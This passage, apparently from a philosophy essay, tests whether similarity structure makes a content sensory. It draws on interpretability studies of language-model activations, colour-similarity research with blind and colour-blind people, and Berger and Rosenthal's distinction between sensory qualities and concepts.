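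The researchers reduced each activation to its main dimensions and fitted a linear formula that converted these into a position on a sphere. To test the formula, they left out one object at a time and predicted its position. In six of the models, the median error at the best layers was 12 to 21 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for random guesses. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the map is imprecise but clearly present.

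The sky map also seems to be curved. A flat chart of the whole sky puts neighboring places on opposite edges, but Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign of that break in the main dimensions. The stars are scattered irregularly over the sphere, unlike the evenly spaced days of the week, so no rotation would exchange them while preserving the pattern. This gives the map the asymmetry that structuralists need.

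Stars are visible, and Rosenthal counts visible location as a sensory quality, but a star's place on the celestial sphere differs from its place in someone's field of view. When an observer turns their head, Orion shifts in their field of view while its celestial coordinates stay the same. It has those coordinates even at noon, when nobody can see it.

Nobody has shown that the models use the map, which weakens this example. The models can locate the stars much more accurately than the map suggests. In gpt-oss-120b, the map hardly appeared in the main test, yet the model could place over 70 per cent of the objects within one degree when asked for their coordinates. The map was also much fainter when the unfinished sentences were about things such as an object's temperature or mythology. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what role the map plays. The sky map is irregular, but unlike the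 simple circles used for sums, it has no known use.

### People who have never seen colour

People born blind provide a closer test. Their judgements of colour similarity resemble those of sighted people, and they use what they know about colours in conversation and reasoning. In 1978, Gloria Marmor asked participants to rank 36 pairs of colour words by similarity. The rankings of 16 congenitally blind students produced an approximate colour circle. According to The American Scholar, the early-blind group tended to swap gold with yellow and purple with violet. Their answers also varied more than those of the other groups.

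Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, used nine hue names and included people with three types of colour blindness. The rankings of the totally blind participants all fell outside the range for people with normal colour vision, though some overlapped with those of the colour-blind. A structuralist can therefore say that people born blind have only a rough version of the colour space, and that this is not enough to make a content sensory.

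This reply does not work for the colour-blind participants. Their rankings of colour names produced the full colour circle, but when they ranked the colours themselves, the circle collapsed along its red-green dimension. The structure of what the words meant to them therefore differed from the structure of how the colours looked to them. If the full circle were enough to provide the corresponding qualities, understanding the words would have given them typical experiences of red and green, but the second task shows that they lack the usual contrast between the two.

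Shepard and Cooper also tested a rod monochromat, someone whose eyes cannot distinguish hues. This person's ranking of the colour names roughly matched those of people with normal colour vision. One participant is little evidence about how common this is, but one case is enough for the objection to sufficiency. A structuralist could still reasonably insist on a closer match or a space with far more than nine colours, although the same nine names produced the usual colour circle for the sighted participants.

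People can learn such a structure without seeing colours, for example from speakers who describe things as "red hot" or "icy blue". Blind adults seem to group colours partly by metaphorical temperature. In *How the Blind "See" Colour*, Saysani (2017) used multidimensional scaling to study the ideas of colour that congenitally blind people form and those that people who lose their sight later retain. *Consensus Paper*, a survey of research on abstract concepts, reports that blind people know that colours form a circle and that red is closer to orange than to green.

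Congenitally blind people also know more about colour than which colours are similar. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt 2021) describes a study by Judy Kim and colleagues of 20 congenitally blind and 19 sighted people. Participants explained why objects have their colours and judged how likely two objects of the same kind were to match. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the blind participants sometimes disagreed with the sighted ones about arbitrary facts, such as bananas being yellow, but reasoned in the same way about why bananas have their colour and gave the same judgements about whether two bananas would match. The result shows how much someone can understand about colour through language, though the study didn't measure the structure of the colour space.

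Brain scans suggest that the two groups represent these similarities differently. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which sighted and blind people judged the similarity of colour words in a scanner. The researchers used adaptation, the tendency of a brain region to respond less to something similar to what it has just processed. Colour similarity affected responses in part of the V4 complex in sighted people, but in language-related areas of the upper temporal lobe in blind people. A second experiment, on the typical colours of objects, gave a consistent result.

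Blind people's concepts of colour suggest that a content can be non-sensory without being an ordinary abstract concept like justice. In BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019), the neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza likens their knowledge of "red" to anyone's knowledge of "justice". He and Ella Striem-Amit had compared brain activity for several kinds of word. But *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites work by Striem-Amit and colleagues as evidence that blind adults respond differently to words such as "rainbow" and "freedom".

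The location of the activity does not establish whether the content is sensory either. The region active in sighted people may help them remember or imagine colours as well as see them. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* adds that object knowledge in the visual cortex depends on a connection with the language system. The deciding factor seems to be whether an area can help a person see, and language areas can hold the same ordering without doing so.

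The strongest remaining reply is that blind people's colour structure guides no visual discrimination. This would also apply to a blind expert who had learned the relations among millions of shades. But anyone who gives this reply abandons the claim that structure and use are sufficient to make a content sensory. Blind people do use the structure, for example when they judge that red is closer to orange than to green, so saying that this is the wrong use adds a further condition.

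One could instead say that blind people have colour qualities but are not conscious of them, since Rosenthal allows unconscious qualities. But his evidence for such qualities comes from stimuli that affect a person's responses without the person noticing, and nothing comparable happens when a blind person holds a red shirt. The person can report knowing that red resembles orange, so that knowledge isn't unconscious. *Non-visual colour* describes interviews in which people who had lost colour vision could still remember and even visualise colours, whereas colour was more abstract for those who had never had it. The second group still had colour preferences and emotional associations with colours, so these do not show that someone has colour qualities.

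### Loudness and price

A model can also match a sensory structure perfectly because a non-sensory domain happens to have the same shape. Loudness runs from soft to loud, and price from cheap to expensive. Suppose a listener notices a difference between two sounds only if one is at least 10 per cent more intense, and a shopper ignores any price difference below 10 per cent. Each scale then has about seven noticeable steps from 100 to 200 units of intensity or price, and another seven from 200 to 400. The two scales have the same order and spacing.

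Newman's problem arose because an investigator could invent a relation to produce a match. Here the listener and the shopper really use both relations, so a rule against invented relations does not exclude the match. If the shape of the scale made loudness sensory, it would make price sensory too.

The structuralist's best response is to compare larger structures. Loudness is one dimension of a space that also includes pitch and timbre, and that space is part of a larger structure covering all the senses. Price is instead related to income, quality and scarcity. A description that included all these relations would distinguish the two scales, even though they match when considered alone.

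But the structuralist has to decide what the larger structure includes. If it covers only the senses, someone must already have classed loudness as sensory and price as not sensory, so the structure cannot explain what makes loudness sensory. If it covers everything a person can compare, it will include prices and dates as well as sounds. Loudness and price will have different places in it, but that difference won't show which of them is sensory.

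Requiring a wider match would not exclude language models, which have activations for "loud", "shrill" and "expensive" and could in principle reproduce the relations among all the words that people use for sensations. The structuralist could also require connections to ears and eyes, which a text-only model lacks. Those connections distinguish loudness from price, but they are causal connections to stimuli, not similarities among qualities.

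Language models use one structure for different subjects. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that help add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The same pattern can stand for 14 in an addition problem and for February in a question about months.

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) studies how models separate relations from the things they relate. One prompt said that Alice had a daughter, Beth, who had a daughter, Carol. Another described the same relations among Daisy, Eve and Fiona. When the researchers replaced the activations for the first mention of Beth with those for Eve, the model behaved as though Eve had taken Beth's place as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother.

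Similar results held for orderings such as comparisons of age. Roughly, the activation for a person was the sum of one part for the name and another for the role, so the experimenters could change either separately. The experiments illustrate how a model could store a structure that doesn't determine what it is about, but they don't show that a model uses a single ordering for both loudness and price.

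### The metaphysical claim

These cases count against the claim that having a certain similarity structure is what makes a content sensory. Researchers can still use similarity to study human vision, because they already know that their participants can see.

Negro (2025) also argues directly against structuralism as a metaphysical view in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*. Kleiner, in *Three Comments in Case of a Structural Turn in Consciousness Science*, lists the metaphysical premises of structuralist approaches as one of the things researchers should clarify early on.

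A structuralist could accept that something other than similarity structure makes a state sensory, and still hold that the state's place among other sensory states makes it an experience of red rather than green. Likewise, a bishop differs from a rook because of the moves it can make, but a table of those moves isn't a game of chess. Clark takes a similar view. He identifies sensory processes by their place in the pathways from the sense organs, then uses similarities to distinguish their qualities.

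This more modest view is consistent with all three kinds of case. On this view, dates, prices and blind people's colour concepts have structure but lack whatever makes a structure sensory. A defender of the strong form can still hold that qualities have no intrinsic nature, provided the extra condition concerns how the states relate to stimuli or to the rest of the mind. But the defender cannot infer sensory qualities from a structural match alone, however exact.

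### Telling present things apart

The most obvious condition to add is that a sensory state must help its owner discriminate stimuli that are present. Rosenthal includes this in his definition of a sensory quality. It explains why a sighted person's experience of red is sensory and a blind person's concept of red isn't. It also excludes prices and celestial coordinates, since sense organs don't detect either.

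A quality-space theory cannot require a stimulus to be present every time a state is sensory, because people see colours in dreams, and someone who went blind at thirty may still be able to picture a sunset. A defender can say that these states belong to types that enable people to discriminate between stimuli, or once did. This applies to the person who lost their sight but not to a text-only model, whose colour activations have never had this role.

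The discrimination must also be of the right kind. A blind person with a device that speaks the names of colours can tell a red shirt from an orange one, and may use their knowledge of colour similarities to choose a matching tie. But their sensory states distinguish only the sounds "red" and "orange", and they infer the colours from those sounds.

A hex code gives a language model information about colour in much the same way. GPT-4's close match with human colour ratings shows that it can use such information well, but the code is a description that someone has already extracted from a colour. By contrast, a model that receives an image gets numbers that vary with the light that reached a camera, and its inner states can help it tell one patch from another without anyone supplying a name.

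The camera between the model and the light is not a serious objection to calling the model's states sensory, since an eye also converts light into another kind of signal. It is harder to say how much processing may come between a stimulus and a sensory state. The blind person's device also contains a light sensor, and the words it speaks vary with the light. One difference is that the device reduces each colour to a name, so two shades with the same name produce the same sound. But a device with a separate word for every discriminable shade would remove that difference, and it seems its owner would still lack colour vision. A fine-grained role in discrimination is therefore not enough to make a state sensory unless the theory can distinguish perceiving a property from inferring it.

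### Qualities and concepts

Berger and Rosenthal offer a way to draw that distinction. They hold that sensory qualities and concepts represent in different ways. A quality of red represents the shade it enables a perceiver to tell apart from others, and it is accurate only if an instance of that shade caused it. Seeing a red patch requires such a quality, while seeing it as a red patch also requires concepts of the kind that occur in thought.

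Berger and Rosenthal describe two main differences between qualities and concepts. Qualities represent families of properties whose range depends on what the senses and the brain can discriminate, whereas concepts can enter into an open-ended variety of relations. Concepts also combine into whole thoughts, while a quality works more like a single term. Someone can think that a tomato is not green, or that it is round if it is red, but no quality represents a negation or a condition. The sight of the tomato can still lead to such thoughts. Berger and Rosenthal call the step from quality to concept "quasi-inferential" because it resembles an inference but begins with something that has no conceptual content.

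This account also explains why perceptions often resist correction. A pile of laundry may still look like a horse to someone who knows there is no horse in the room. The shape and colour qualities come from the senses, so they persist despite the belief and keep suggesting "horse". But persistence alone is not a reliable sign of a sensory quality. A strong habit of thought can also survive evidence against it, and a language model may go back to describing bananas as yellow after a story has described them as blue.

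Berger and Rosenthal also address the objection that people see many more shades than they have concepts for, so conceptual content could not capture what they see. They answer that people can specify any shade by combining comparative concepts, such as being brighter than one colour or closer to another. If they are right, a person born blind could in principle have a conceptual description of every place in colour space, with all the relations correct. On their account, that person would still lack the qualities, despite the perfect match in structure.

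Infants seem to show the reverse. They can discriminate colours, but they fail to use colour to keep track of an object that briefly disappears, and children under three have difficulty learning colour words. Ned Block takes this as evidence for perception without colour concepts. Berger and Rosenthal agree that simple discrimination needs only qualities, but suggest that limited attention may explain the tracking failures. Infants are therefore weaker evidence than blind people for separating qualities from concepts, because infants might have rudimentary colour concepts that the tests miss.

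By Berger and Rosenthal's criteria, a text-only model's colour contents look conceptual. The word "red" can appear in a negation, a conditional or a story about an imaginary planet, and the model has to take account of the whole sentence. Its activations represent colours through the open-ended relations of language, even if researchers can find an accurate colour space in those activations. Exactly matching the similarities humans perceive between colours would give the model better concepts of how colours compare, just as further study would for the blind expert.

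The criteria for qualities would admit too much on their own. Paul Revere's lanterns, for example, were a closed family of two signals, neither of which could represent a negation, but nobody would call their contents sensory. They don't qualify because a sensory quality must represent a stimulus property by enabling a perceiver to discriminate it. Berger and Rosenthal's proposal thus adds to the discrimination requirement rather than replacing it. The talking device fails their test because its owner learns the colour by understanding a word.

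Models that take images would allow a more informative test. A researcher could give one a picture of a blue banana with a caption calling it yellow, then examine the activations at successive layers. Some early activations might still track the blue in the image, vary gradually with its shade, and be used to compare patches of colour, while later activations combined this information with the caption to form a judgement. If so, the model would have something like the division between qualities and concepts. Berger and Rosenthal could still deny that the early states had sensory qualities, because the experiment would not show that those states were mental.
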